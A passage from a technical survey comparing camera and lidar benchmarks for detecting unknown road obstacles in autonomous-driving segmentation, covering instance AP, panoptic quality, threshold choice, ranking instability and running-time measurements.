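A method submits a list of masks, each with a confidence. A mask is correct if its IoU with a labelled object reaches a threshold $t$. AP$_t$ is the average precision at that threshold, computed over masks ranked by confidence instead of pixels. The main score, here called instance AP to distinguish it from the pixel measure, is the average over ten thresholds:

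$$\text{instance AP} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t \in \{50, 55, \dots, 95\}} \text{AP}_t.$$

A nearly perfect pixel map can score zero. Suppose, for example, that two sheep of 5,000 pixels each touch in the image, and a detector marks both completely, plus 100 pixels of grass.

| | One mask for both sheep | One mask for each |
|---|---|---|
| Share of marked pixels that show a sheep | 99% | 99% |
| Adjusted IoU in SegmentMeIfYouCan | 0.99 | 0.99 |
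| IoU with each sheep in OoDIS | 0.495 | 0.99 |
| Instance AP | 0% | 100% |

SegmentMeIfYouCan treats the two touching sheep as one region, so its component scores don't penalize a prediction that merges them. In OoDIS, the merged mask is too large to match either sheep at any overlap threshold.

Whether a car needs to detect objects separately depends on what they are. A stack of boxes blocks the road however many there are, but two sheep can walk in different directions. Nekrasov and colleagues argue that a planner needs objects to be detected separately to anticipate how a scene may change.

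OoDIS also scores objects as small as 10 pixels, whereas SegmentMeIfYouCan's default procedure deletes predicted regions smaller than 50 or 500 pixels. The IoU thresholds are very strict for such small objects. If the predicted mask for an object 5 pixels wide and 2 pixels high is shifted one pixel sideways, the IoU is 8/12, or 0.67, and the mask fails at six of the ten thresholds. The same shift on an object 100 pixels wide and 40 pixels high gives an IoU of 0.98.

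### Baselines and the scores of 2026

The first evaluation compared three methods. U3HS groups uncertain pixels by learned features that should be similar within one object. Mask2Anomaly takes connected regions of high OOD score and discards those that look like known classes. UGainS picks points spread over areas with high RbA scores and uses SAM to outline whatever lies at each point.

Delić and colleagues added SAFe in 2026. It thresholds its OOD map, finds connected regions, and replaces them with SAM3 masks that fit all or part of each region. The table gives instance AP in per cent, with AP$_{50}$ in brackets. The last column averages the datasets, weighted by number of images. For SAFe, this report calculates that average from the other three columns.

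| Method | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U3HS | 0.2 (0.7) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.2 (0.6) | 0.2 (0.6) |
| Mask2Anomaly | 11.7 (23.6) | 4.8 (9.0) | 17.2 (28.4) | 13.7 (24.3) |
| UGainS | 27.1 (45.8) | 11.4 (19.2) | 27.2 (46.5) | 25.2 (42.8) |
| SAFe | 32.6 (51.6) | 17.7 (26.3) | 41.7 (66.7) | 35.5 (56.3) |

SAFe has a pixel AP of 95.5% on the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan. The much lower score of 41.7% on RoadObstacle21 shows that outlining each object is much harder than flagging its pixels. Scores for outlining objects can still improve enough to distinguish good methods, while pixel AP is already close to its maximum.

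RoadAnomaly21 is the hardest of the three, partly because a single image can contain several dozen sheep. SAFe may have particular trouble with flocks, because after looking for one mask that fits a region, it adds only masks that cover at least 10% of what remains. One sheep in a touching flock of thirty covers about 3%, so SAFe would normally skip it. The overall score shows little of this difficulty, because RoadAnomaly21 has only 13% of the images, despite having 43% of the objects.

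Small objects are hard for every method. On objects under 1,000 pixels (about 32 × 32), UGainS has an instance AP of 8.5% and Mask2Anomaly 1.3%. On objects over 10,000 pixels, Mask2Anomaly does better, with 32.2% compared with 17.4% for UGainS. One possible reason is that SAM, given a single point, outlines part of a large object instead of the whole.

The second task in OoDIS requires boxes instead of masks, and scores are lower still: 11.1% for UGainS, 1.2% for Mask2Anomaly and 0.2% for U3HS. Small errors at the edge of an object can make a box much less accurate. If a mask covers a 20 by 20 pixel object perfectly but has a stray line of 20 pixels sticking out to one side, the mask IoU is still 0.95. The box around that mask is twice as wide as it should be, so the box IoU is only 0.5.

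UGainS outputs about 12 predictions per image, while the average image contains about two objects. At least four fifths of the predictions therefore match nothing, though Nekrasov and colleagues deliberately set low confidence thresholds. UGainS has a recall of 39.1%, averaged over the IoU thresholds, with up to 10 boxes per image, and allowing 100 raises it only to 41.5%. They take this small gain as a sign that the methods can't cope with crowded scenes. The gain is also consistent with the small number of predictions, since a method that outputs a dozen boxes cannot find every animal in a flock of forty sheep.

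Delić and colleagues also tested whether a method can sort unknown objects into new categories, using a benchmark called PANIC. SAFe's groups were purer than those of the best earlier method (homogeneity of 92.4% against 78.3%), but it split objects of one kind across groups more often (completeness of 71.8% against 77.6%). Completeness alone is easy to achieve, since an algorithm that put everything into one group scored 100% in their validation tests.

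### Why lidar makes the task different

A lidar sends out laser pulses and measures how long each reflection takes to return. The result is a point cloud, a set of positions in space. Lidar gives accurate distances and works in the dark, but it samples the scene far more coarsely than a camera.

For *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) recorded unknown objects with a roof-mounted lidar and eight cameras that together cover all directions. The lidar has 128 beams spread over 45 degrees vertically, or one about every 0.35 degrees. Neighbouring beams are 6 cm apart at 10 m and 31 cm apart at 50 m, so six or seven beams hit a 40 cm tall bucket at 10 m, but only one or two hit it at 50 m. The car has two types of camera, and in the one with the narrower field of view, the bucket would still be about 15 pixels tall at 50 m.

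A typical scan has around 100,000 points, and a few dozen of them belong to unknown objects. Random scores would give an AP of about 0.08%, compared with 0.3% on the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan.

### STU: the recordings and labels

STU has 70 sequences with unknown objects. The validation set has 19 of them (1,960 scans), and the test set, whose labels are private, has 51 (8,022 scans). In 68 sequences, the team placed the objects itself, on quiet roads with a lookout at each end. The other two show objects found in normal traffic, such as a bucket on a highway. With only two natural sequences, STU is essentially a staged dataset, although *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* praises its mix of staged and natural scenes for balancing coverage and realism. The test sequences come from only six streets, so its 8,022 scans are much less varied than one would expect from so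 many.

Annotators labeled each point "inlier" (any known class), "outlier" (an unknown object) or "unlabeled" (ignored in scoring). Unlabeled points include lamps, parking meters and utility boxes, which networks have already seen in training, as they have the void pixels of Cityscapes. To avoid testing on such objects, Nekrasov and colleagues checked the leftover categories of two large lidar datasets, SemanticKITTI and nuScenes, and chose objects that appear in neither, including chairs, ladders, umbrellas, stuffed animals and a surfboard.

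Some lidar research tests on objects that have no class of their own. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs*, Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner (2025) used the SemanticKITTI class that contains bins, placards and animals. Their method draws 20 versions of a statistical model of the network's features and measures how much the resulting labels disagree. It reached an AP of 37.7% and an FPR95 of 40.1%. These results are good evidence that the method finds objects without their own class, but weaker evidence that it finds objects absent from the training scans.

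The STU labels cover every visible point, including unknown objects up to 150 m away. Scoring stops at 50 m because the SemanticKITTI training labels stop there. Object scores exclude objects with fewer than five points.

### Scores for points and for objects

For single points, STU uses AP, FPR95 and AUROC. For objects, it counts a predicted group of points as correct if its IoU with a labelled object exceeds 50%. Segmentation quality (SQ) is the average IoU of these matches. Two scores multiply it by different measures of detection:

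$$\text{PQ} = \text{SQ} \times \frac{TP}{TP + \tfrac{1}{2}FP + \tfrac{1}{2}FN}, \qquad \text{UQ} = \text{SQ} \times \frac{TP}{TP + FN}.$$

False alarms lower panoptic quality (PQ) but do not affect unknown quality (UQ). All baselines use Mask4Former-3D, a lidar counterpart of the mask-based networks described earlier. The test results, in per cent, are as follows.

| Method | AP | FPR95 | Objects found | UQ | PQ |
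|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 5.2 | 58.1 | 16.8 | 14.2 | 8.8 |
| Void classifier | 3.9 | 78.6 | 17.6 | 14.9 | 6.9 |
| Maximum logit | 1.0 | 81.5 | 26.1 | 21.7 | 1.8 |
| RbA | 0.8 | 100.0 | 24.0 | 20.0 | 2.7 |
| MC dropout | 0.1 | 82.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Maximum logit found the most objects and has the highest UQ, but its PQ implies about 23 false objects for every real one in the data, compared with about two for the ensemble. PQ is the more useful score here because braking for that many false objects would keep a car from driving normally.

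The ranking is very different from the one for camera images. On RoadObstacle21, the ensemble's AP was 1.1% and RbA's was 95.1%, though that version of RbA was trained with stand-in objects, unlike the lidar version. Nekrasov and colleagues found that the lidar networks assign known classes to unknown objects with high confidence, for example labelling a chair on the road "other vehicle". The ensemble does better because its three networks sometimes predict different known classes for the same object.

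AP falls steeply with distance:

| Method | 0–10 m | 10–20 m | 20–30 m | 30–40 m | 40–50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 7.63 | 8.49 | 3.42 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Void classifier | 2.95 | 1.78 | 1.98 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Maximum logit | 2.25 | 1.53 | 1.20 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| RbA | 1.85 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Some of the drop may be due to a smaller share of unknown points at long range, which lowers the AP expected by chance. Even so, an AP of 0.03% means that a distant warning is almost always false. At 50 km/h, a car covers 30 m in about two seconds.

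In a control experiment in the supplement, the team ran camera methods on the front image and scored them on the lidar points visible in it. On the validation sequences, RbA had an AP of 37.1% from camera images, while the best lidar baseline had 6.9%. The comparison is uneven because the lidar methods had to cover all directions and the camera methods only one. Still, the large gap is consistent with the bucket example, in which the camera resolves far more detail.

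The camera methods also had a poor FPR95, at 62% or more. One cause is that Cityscapes, on which these networks were trained, labels car parks and the backs of traffic signs as void, while STU counts them as known.

### Teaching a lidar network with bumps in the road

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reported an AP of 61.3% on the STU test set, about twelve times that of the ensemble. Their network trains on stand-in unknown objects made from the training scans themselves:

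1. Pick a random patch of road.
2. Generate Perlin noise over it, a smooth random pattern that computer graphics uses for natural-looking textures.
3. Raise the points where the noise is highest.
4. Keep the largest connected bump and label it unknown.

The network has one output for each known class and an equal number of extra outputs for unknown objects. If $A$ is the sum of the exponentials of the known-class outputs and $B$ the same sum for the extra ones, the OOD score is

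$$s = w \, \log\frac{A + B}{A}.$$

With $w = 1$, a point with $A = 90$ and $B = 10$ scores 0.11, and one with $A = 10$ and $B = 90$ scores 2.30. The network learns the weight $w$, which is at least 1, by comparing the outputs at a point with typical patterns for each class. The weight is learned because road and buildings supply most of the points, and a fixed formula tends to treat rare classes such as bicycles as unknown.

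The void points also serve in training, but with a target of 0.9 instead of 1, so that the network doesn't simply memorise bins and parking meters. (As printed, one term of the training objective would push known points towards high scores, which contradicts another term. The signs are probably swapped.)

The result shows that lidar methods can score higher than they did in 2025. It is less clear how far this carries over to other hazards, because STU's objects mostly stand on the road, and a raised patch of road resembles them more than it does, for example, a cable hanging across the lane.

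### DriveOSS: known and unknown classes in bad weather

In scenes with unknown objects, STU merges all known classes into a single label, so it can't measure whether a network that detects a ladder can still distinguish cars from people in the same scan. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) keeps 19 known classes separate in such scenes and adds recordings in darkness, rain and snow. The recording car carried six cameras and the same model of lidar as STU's.

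| Part | Sequences | Scans | Unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 9 | 2,240 | no |
| Validation, known classes | 10 | 2,384 | no |
| Validation, unknown objects | 17 | 4,278 | yes |
| Test | 16 | 3,759 | yes |

The recordings without unknown objects and the two parts with them all come from different places. The networks also train on SemanticKITTI and a rainy Australian dataset, but never on unknown objects.

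DriveOSS measures open-IoU, as ISSU does for images, using a threshold that catches 95% of the unknown points in the validation set. This threshold stays fixed for the test, which is more realistic than choosing it using the test labels. A separate IoU for unknown objects measures how accurately a method marks them.

The definition of an unknown object is more questionable. Anything outside the 19 classes counts as unknown if it is on or right next to the drivable surface, while permanent fixtures farther away are excluded. The unknown objects include small bins and advertising signs, but SemanticKITTI contains bins and advertising posts as unlabelled background. The networks' training data therefore included some of these objects, which STU was meant to avoid.

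The test set also has limited weather coverage. Night, cloud, rain and snow have two sequences each, and 77% of the unknown points come from clear scenes. The main results pool all conditions, so a method could fail in snow with little effect on its overall score.

### What the DriveOSS results show

The table lists selected test results in per cent. LIDO is a lidar method that produces labels and OOD scores together. The other methods add a simple score to an existing segmentation network.

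| Method | Input | AP | FPR95 | Open-IoU | IoU, unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDO | lidar | 4.4 | 32.7 | 23.0 | 1.07 |
| LCPS, entropy | lidar | 1.4 | 47.0 | 20.8 | 0.61 |
| LCPS, entropy | lidar and camera | 1.6 | 54.4 | 17.4 | 0.57 |
| Mask4Former-3D, RbA | lidar | 12.6 | 100.0 | 9.6 | 0.32 |
| Mask4Former-3D, RbA | lidar and camera | 5.8 | 100.0 | 11.3 | 0.21 |

AP and FPR95 again rank the methods differently. RbA has the highest AP, but catching 95% of the unknown points with it would mean flagging every point. LIDO has about a third of RbA's AP and by far the lowest FPR95.

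No method is close to usable at the chosen threshold. LIDO's IoU of 1.07% for unknown objects means that roughly 99 of every 100 points it flags are ordinary. These false alarms also replace correct labels of known classes. LIDO scores 41.0% mIoU on the known classes without the threshold and 23.0% open-IoU with it. For traffic signs, the score falls from 70.3% to 0.2% because the threshold causes nearly all of them to be labelled as unknown.

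Adding a camera to Mask4Former-3D raised its mIoU on ordinary scenes by 13.5 points but lowered it by 2.7 points in the test scenes, and it lowered AUROC for unknown objects with all five scores. Yan and colleagues conclude that features tuned for known classes don't necessarily separate unknown ones. But their combined models used only the front camera of the car's six, while the lidar covers all directions, so most of the points to the sides and rear had no matching image. This is a weak test of combining the two sensors, and the camera experiment in STU suggests that a better test might give a different result.

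Speed is less of a problem. LIDO processes a scan in 68 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, which is fast enough for ten scans a second.

### Is DriveOSS the first of its kind?

The paper's abstract calls DriveOSS the first real-world, multi-sensor dataset designed for "3D anomaly segmentation and open-set semantic segmentation". The introduction and conclusion make this claim only for open-set semantic segmentation.

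STU does not contradict the narrower claim, because its test scenes have no separate labels for known classes. But for anomaly segmentation, STU provided real lidar scans, synchronised cameras and point labels more than a year earlier. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this indirectly by describing STU as one of the first datasets of that kind.

STU's claim is also limited, because it covers only public road-hazard datasets with dense 3D labels. Nekrasov and colleagues name two earlier lidar datasets, TOR4D and Rare4D, that their owners never released, and a public one, SOD, whose lidar has only 16 beams.

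### What video adds

With a single frame, a detector has only one chance. In a video, a system can require an alarm to persist for three frames before it reacts, which removes false alarms that last only one or two frames. At ten frames a second, this delays the reaction by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 3 m.

Single-frame scores can't predict how well such a rule works, because neighbouring frames look almost the same. A detector that misses a grey crate on grey asphalt in one frame will probably miss it again in the next. A detector that misses an object in 10% of frames will therefore probably miss it three times in a row more often than the one time in a thousand expected if the misses were random.

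In the OoDIS paper, Nekrasov and colleagues list three video datasets from 2022 for tracking unknown objects:

| Dataset | Images | Sequences | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street Obstacle Sequences | 1,129 | 20 | placed by the team |
| Carla Wildlife | 1,210 | 26 | simulated |
| Wuppertal Obstacle Sequences | 938 | 44 | placed by the team |

None of the three has a hidden test set.

In tracking, a method must give an object the same identity in every frame. A common measure is multiple-object tracking accuracy (MOTA):

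$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\text{misses} + \text{false alarms} + \text{identity switches}}{\text{labelled objects, summed over frames}}.$$

Suppose a crate is visible in 20 frames and two detectors each find it in 18, with no false alarms. The first detector misses the crate in the first two frames, then tracks it without a break. The second loses it twice along the way and labels it as a new object each time it finds it again. Both detect the crate in the same number of frames, but MOTA is 90% for the first and 80% for the second, because it counts the two label changes as extra errors. Broken tracks make it harder to estimate how an object moves. However, MOTA does not account for the first detector's delay in finding the crate, which could matter more for a car about to brake.

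The larger benchmarks don't measure any of this yet. ISSU's dashcam clips have labels on about one frame in 18, and its metrics treat each frame separately. Yan and colleagues list DriveOSS's restriction to single frames as a limitation, and Delić and colleagues leave consistency in video to future work. STU would be the easiest to extend, because every unknown object keeps the same ID number throughout its sequence, but its baselines were trained and scored on single scans.

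## What the benchmarks share, where they disagree and what they leave out

The table compares the benchmarks described so far. A dash means that the status of the test labels is unclear.

| Benchmark | Question | Unknown objects | Training data | Scored region | Main metrics | Test labels | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes patch test | Where is the model wrong? | none | Cityscapes | whole image | PAvPU, share of mistakes caught | public | camera |
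| ACDC | Where could people not recognise the content? | none | own images | whole image | uncertainty-aware IoU | private | camera |
| MUAD | What do weather and new classes do to uncertainty? | nine withheld classes, rendered | own images, normal weather | whole image | mIoU, ECE, AUROC, AP | – | simulated camera |
| ValUES, street part | Do the two kinds of uncertainty separate? | none | GTA5 | whole image | AUROC, match with ambiguity | public | camera |
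| Fishyscapes | Which pixels show unknown objects? | pasted, or real | free, with outside objects declared | whole image | AP, FPR95 | private | camera |
| CAOS | Which pixels show unknown objects? | rendered, or withheld everyday classes | own images | whole image | AP, FPR95, AUROC | public | simulated or real camera |
| ISSU | Which pixels are unknown, and are the others labelled correctly? | real, Indian roads | own images or Cityscapes | whole image, or road | AP, FPR95, open-IoU | – | camera |
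| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | Which regions show unknown objects? | real, web photographs | free | whole image | AP, FPR95, component F1 | private | camera |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | What is lying on the road? | real, placed by the team | free | road | AP, FPR95, component F1 | private | camera |
| BRAVO | Are labels and confidence both reliable? | real and artificial | fixed for each track | whole image | BRAVO index | partly private | camera |
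| OoDIS | Where is each unknown object? | from three earlier test sets | COCO stand-ins allowed | objects of 10 pixels or more | instance AP | private | camera |
| STU | Which lidar points are unknown objects? | real, mostly placed by the team | SemanticKITTI for the baselines | points within 50 m | AP, FPR95, PQ | private | lidar, cameras |
| DriveOSS | Which points are unknown, and are the others labelled correctly? | real, on or beside the road | own scans and two other datasets | labelled points | AP, FPR95, open-IoU | – | lidar, cameras |

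Nearly all of these benchmarks score one frame at a time, most use the Cityscapes classes, and most tests for unknown objects report AP and FPR95. The shared metrics make results look more comparable than they are. Papers also obscure differences between the benchmarks. For example, De Martino and colleagues describe Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan as scoring only the road, but this is true only of SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle track.

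### Rankings change from one dataset to the next

Chan and colleagues ran the same methods on four datasets with the same evaluation program. The table gives a selection of their results as AP in per cent. The Mahalanobis score measures how far a pixel's internal features lie from the average features of the nearest known class, relative to how much those features normally vary.

| Method | RoadAnomaly21 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, public images | RoadObstacle21 | LostAndFound-NoKnown |
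|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximised entropy | 85.5 | 44.3 | 85.1 | 77.9 |
| SynBoost | 56.4 | 64.9 | 70.3 | 81.8 |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3 | 5.1 | 37.2 | 57.1 |
| Embedding density | 37.5 | 8.9 | 0.8 | 61.7 |
| Void classifier | 36.8 | 11.7 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 28.0 | 5.6 | 15.7 | 30.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 20.0 | 32.9 | 20.9 | 55.0 |
| Chance | 14.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Of the ten methods tested on all four datasets, maximised entropy and SynBoost always take the top two places, and the deep ensemble always comes last or second to last. The order of the other seven changes a lot between datasets. For example, the Mahalanobis score rises from ninth on RoadAnomaly21 to third on Fishyscapes, while image resynthesis falls from third to ninth.

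For these ten methods, the rank correlation between two datasets ranges from 0.44 to 0.78, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. It is only 0.62 between Fishyscapes Lost and Found and LostAndFound-NoKnown, even though both use the same original recordings.

The top two methods also swap places. SynBoost leads by about 21 points on Fishyscapes but trails by 29 on RoadAnomaly21. Chance variation between training runs does not explain the swap, because SynBoost would still lead on Fishyscapes with the 55% it averaged over five runs on that benchmark's public images.

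The comparison is weaker because Chan and colleagues took most methods in the form their developers had published, so the underlying segmentation networks differ. Embedding density, for instance, uses an older feature extractor than maximum softmax probability does. This affects which method ranks first on any one dataset, but it can't by itself explain why the ranking changes between datasets, because each method uses the same network on all of them.

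### Streets, labels and object size

Embedding density scored only 0.8% on RoadObstacle21, compared with 61.7% on LostAndFound-NoKnown. The best explanation is RoadObstacle21's unfamiliar road surfaces, because both datasets evaluate only the road and their obstacles are about the same size, covering on average 0.08% and 0.10% of the image.

The region scores show that the method still found obstacles on RoadObstacle21 but also flagged the road around them. It covered the obstacles almost equally well on both datasets, with an average sIoU of 37.8% on LostAndFound-NoKnown and 35.6% on RoadObstacle21. But the average share of a flagged region that lay on an obstacle fell from 35.2% to 2.9%, and the method produced about 34 false regions per image on RoadObstacle21.

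*Random Walk on Pixel Manifolds for Anomaly Segmentation of Complex Driving Scenes* (2024) describes Fishyscapes Lost and Found as similar to Cityscapes, and SegmentMeIfYouCan and Road Anomaly as very different from it. Road Anomaly is the older set of 60 web photographs that RoadAnomaly21 extends. *ATTA* (2023) says that Road Anomaly differs from Cityscapes by including villages, mountain roads, snow, fog and darkness, as well as some photographs taken from the roadside.

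The choice of labels also affects the scores. Image resynthesis has an AP of 5.1% on the Fishyscapes images and 57.1% on LostAndFound-NoKnown, although both sets show small obstacles from the same recordings. About 81% of the image area is scored in Fishyscapes, compared with about 15% in LostAndFound-NoKnown, almost all of it road. Scoring the smaller area raises the chance level less than threefold, but the AP of resynthesis rises elevenfold, probably because most of its false alarms lie beside the road. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different selections of images. The AP of the void classifier falls from 11.7% to 4.4%, so leaving out the surroundings doesn't help every method.

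The effect of object size is harder to isolate. The average region in RoadAnomaly21 covers 4.1% of the image, more than 30 times as much as in Fishyscapes Lost and Found, but RoadAnomaly21 also has the most unfamiliar scenes. Size does not explain why SynBoost beats maximised entropy on both sets of LostAndFound images but loses to it on both newer datasets, since the obstacles in one of these, RoadObstacle21, are also small. Either unfamiliar streets hurt SynBoost more, or training on the COCO stand-ins helped maximised entropy more with the objects in the newer datasets.

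Newer methods also rank differently from one benchmark to another. In the comparison by Hölle and colleagues, 13 methods have results on both Road Anomaly and RoadAnomaly21. PixOOD ranks first on Road Anomaly, with an AP of 96.4%, and twelfth on RoadAnomaly21, with 68.9%. This is surprising because the newer set partly consists of the older one. Chan and colleagues removed poor images, corrected labels, introduced void regions and added 68 photographs, and it is unclear which of these changes affects PixOOD's results.

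Averaging over datasets does not solve the problem when methods have results on different datasets. Hölle and colleagues report the lowest average FPR95 for their method, 2.5% over five datasets. UNO has results on only four of them, and the table gives its average as 3.5%. But its four printed values average 2.4%, compared with 2.8% for Hölle and colleagues' method on the same four. If the individual values are correct, UNO has the lower average on the shared datasets, although it does worse on Road Anomaly (7.4% against 4.8%).

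### A car has to choose its threshold in advance

AP summarises performance across all thresholds, and FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that detects 95% of the unknown pixels in the test set. Neither shows whether a threshold chosen on one set of streets works on another.

Suppose the scores of known and unknown pixels are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their means are 0 and 4 respectively. A developer sets the threshold at 2.355 to catch 95% of the unknown pixels. Every score is 1 higher in a second town and 1 lower in a third, perhaps because of the light.

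| Streets | FPR95 | Unknown pixels caught at 2.355 | Known pixels flagged at 2.355 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the developer set the threshold | 0.9% | 95% | 0.9% |
| All scores 1 higher | 0.9% | 99.6% | 8.8% |
| All scores 1 lower | 0.9% | 74% | 0.04% |

FPR95 is the same in all three places, and so is AP if the share of unknown pixels doesn't change. But with the fixed threshold, the car gets nearly ten times as many false alarms in one town and misses a quarter of the unknown pixels in the other.

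Component scores need a threshold, and SegmentMeIfYouCan defaults to the one with the best pixel-level F1 on the test labels. Chan and colleagues checked how much this choice matters by varying the threshold for six methods. For most of them, the default gave nearly the best possible component F1. The largest gap was 4.1 points, for maximum softmax probability on the obstacle track. This shows that the default is a fair way to turn pixel scores into regions, but not how the methods would perform with a threshold chosen on other data, because the study took both the default and the best threshold from the test labels.

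Shoeb and colleagues object that a developer rarely has enough labelled unknown objects to find such a threshold. They add that some methods work only within a narrow range of thresholds, and that the usual metrics don't show this.

*OoDDINO* (2025) argues that objects and scenes vary too much for any fixed threshold. It instead predicts two thresholds from each image's score map, one for the areas that an object detector has marked as suspicious and one for the rest of the image. This may help, but the networks that predict the thresholds also have to work on unfamiliar streets.

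DriveOSS uses a fixed threshold, which is closer to what a car would have to do. But Yan and colleagues set it on validation scenes that contain unknown objects and were recorded with the same equipment as the test scenes, so this is an easy test of whether a threshold still works on new data.

In *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026) use a threshold of 0.5 on five datasets without adjusting it to any of them. They argue that the exact value matters little because most of their scores are close to 0 or 1. The component F1 still ranges from 49.6% on LostAndFound-NoKnown to 5.4% on RoadAnomaly21. Without results at the best threshold for each dataset, readers can't tell how much of that range comes from the threshold.

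A direct test would set each method's threshold on one dataset, apply it unchanged to another, and count the misses and false alarms. No such study seems to exist for the main benchmarks.

### Has the model already seen the objects?

The benchmarks define an unknown object by the classes that the model can predict, not by the images it was trained on. A sheep is unknown to a model with the 19 Cityscapes classes even if the model was trained on thousands of photographs of sheep, which can come from outlier exposure or from pretraining on web images.

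Shoeb and colleagues doubt that objects resembling the stand-ins used in outlier exposure still count as out-of-distribution. They describe the effect of this training as a shift from epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty, because the model has learned to give uncertain predictions for such objects and they are no longer unfamiliar to it. If so, a high score partly measures how well the model recognises objects like the stand-ins, and it is weaker evidence of how well the model would detect an object unlike any of them.

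Hölle and colleagues' results give some support to this worry. They train their method with COCO objects and reach an AP between 91% and 95% on four datasets, but only 80.9% on LostAndFound-NoKnown, whose boxes and pallets they describe as very different from COCO objects. The streets in that dataset closely resemble those of Cityscapes, so domain shift is unlikely to explain the lower AP. PixOOD, which uses no stand-ins, drops from 88.9% on RoadObstacle21 to 85.1% on LostAndFound-NoKnown, while their method drops from 91.1% to 80.9%.

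Their experiment also shows that developers can reduce the problem. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, a plain classifier trained on the same stand-ins had an AP of 73.7% and an FPR95 of 6.6%. Accounting for how little evidence the classifier had for each decision raised AP to 80.9% and cut FPR95 to 1.2%, the largest improvement on any of the five datasets.

Text prompts are another way to give a model information about the test objects. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. With prompts for unknown objects, the method reached an AP of 75.0% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, the highest in the paper's comparison. The method needs no external training samples of unknown objects, but CLIP has already learned what many objects look like, and the prompts specify which of them to look for.

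The counterargument is that manufacturers are free to use any of this in a car. A crate on the road is equally dangerous whether or not the network has seen crates, and a manufacturer has no reason to give up a better detector just to keep the test objects unknown to it. SegmentMeIfYouCan also lets participants choose their own network and training data, so it never required the objects to be new to the network.

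Varghese and colleagues, two of whom work at Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, treat pretraining on large and varied data as an advantage. Their method asks SAM 2, the successor to the Segment Anything Model, to outline the road instead of looking for unknown objects:

1. They mark three points low in the image as road and two points higher up as not road, and draw a box around the bottom 70% of the image.
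2. SAM 2 gives each pixel a raw output $\ell$ for "road". The OOD score is $1 - \sigma(\ell)$, where $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$.
3. They group the pixels with scores above 0.5 into regions and delete very small ones, as well as those that belong to the car's own bonnet.
4. A second pretrained network estimates depth from the single image. If a region has almost the same depth as the road around it, it is probably a manhole cover or a marking, and they delete it.

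SAM 2's training data probably included many kinds of obstacle, but the method only needs an obstacle to look different from the road and does not rely on SAM 2 to name it. Without any training on street scenes, the method reached an AP of 71.5% on LostAndFound-NoKnown and 51.3% on RoadObstacle21.

On RoadAnomaly21, the method's AP was 14.6%, about the same as for random scores. Varghese and colleagues explain that many objects in that dataset are not on the road, and their method was not meant to cover those. The method also depends heavily on the prompt. AP on LostAndFound was 4.5% with a single point marked as road and 24.5% with all five points but no box.

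Pretraining alone does not solve the benchmarks. Shoeb and colleagues applied the maximum logit score to a segmentation network built on DINOv2, without training it on stand-ins for unknown objects, and got an AP of 42.7% on RoadObstacle21 and 60.2% on LostAndFound-NoKnown. Both scores are far below those of the best methods, so seeing similar objects in pretraining doesn't guarantee that a model will flag them.

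The reply is convincing for choosing a detector, because what matters then is whether it finds the obstacles. But the same score is weak evidence of how well the detector finds objects that were missing from its pretraining images, and it is hard to establish which objects are missing from a collection of web images.

### What detection costs

Retraining a network to detect unknown objects usually makes it slightly worse at segmenting known ones. In the experiments of Shoeb and colleagues, maximised entropy lowered mIoU by 1.6 points and RbA lowered it by 2.5. They consider this highly undesirable because a car meets known objects far more often than unknown ones.

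Leaving the segmentation network unchanged avoids the loss. Hölle and colleagues call the extra computation for their small classifier negligible, which is correct for a car that already runs the large version of DINOv2. Any other car would have to run that model as well.

These losses in segmentation accuracy can only be judged within a single experiment, because published accuracies for the same network can differ between papers. The network that SynBoost uses has an mIoU of 83.5% in the Fishyscapes results, while Chan and colleagues report 90.3% on the Cityscapes validation images. The higher figure may mean that the network had trained on those images.

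The methods differ far more in running time than in accuracy loss. On the graphics card that Chan and colleagues used, maximum softmax probability took 1.2 seconds per image, embedding density took 10.7 and the Mahalanobis score took 63.6. ODIN, which slightly alters the image before computing softmax confidence, took 16.7 seconds.

Shoeb and colleagues name running time as a key disadvantage of methods that generate a second image, but the measurements only partly support this. Image resynthesis took 1.4 seconds, though with a lighter segmentation network, and SynBoost took 2.1 seconds with the same network as maximum softmax probability. Shoeb and colleagues also report that ATTA, which adapts to new streets while driving, nearly doubles the running time of the method it modifies.

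Such figures can depend more on the code than on the method. De Martino and colleagues found that PixOOD spent most of its time on the final scoring step, which ran on the CPU and handled one class at a time. They moved this step to the GPU and then compiled the whole program for the hardware. The table gives the time per image with the small version of DINOv2 and images 640 pixels wide.

| Version | Embedded computer (Jetson AGX Orin) | Desktop graphics card (RTX 4060) |
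|---|---|---|
| Original code | 234.7 ms | 106.0 ms |
| Scoring on the graphics processor | 62.1 ms | 22.8 ms |
| Compiled for the hardware | 13.3 ms | 5.5 ms |

The target was 25 images per second, or 40 ms per image. The final version meets it easily, even on the embedded computer, where it uses 0.44 joules per image. Moving the scoring step changed AP by less than 0.15%. The times exclude loading the image and preparing it for the network.

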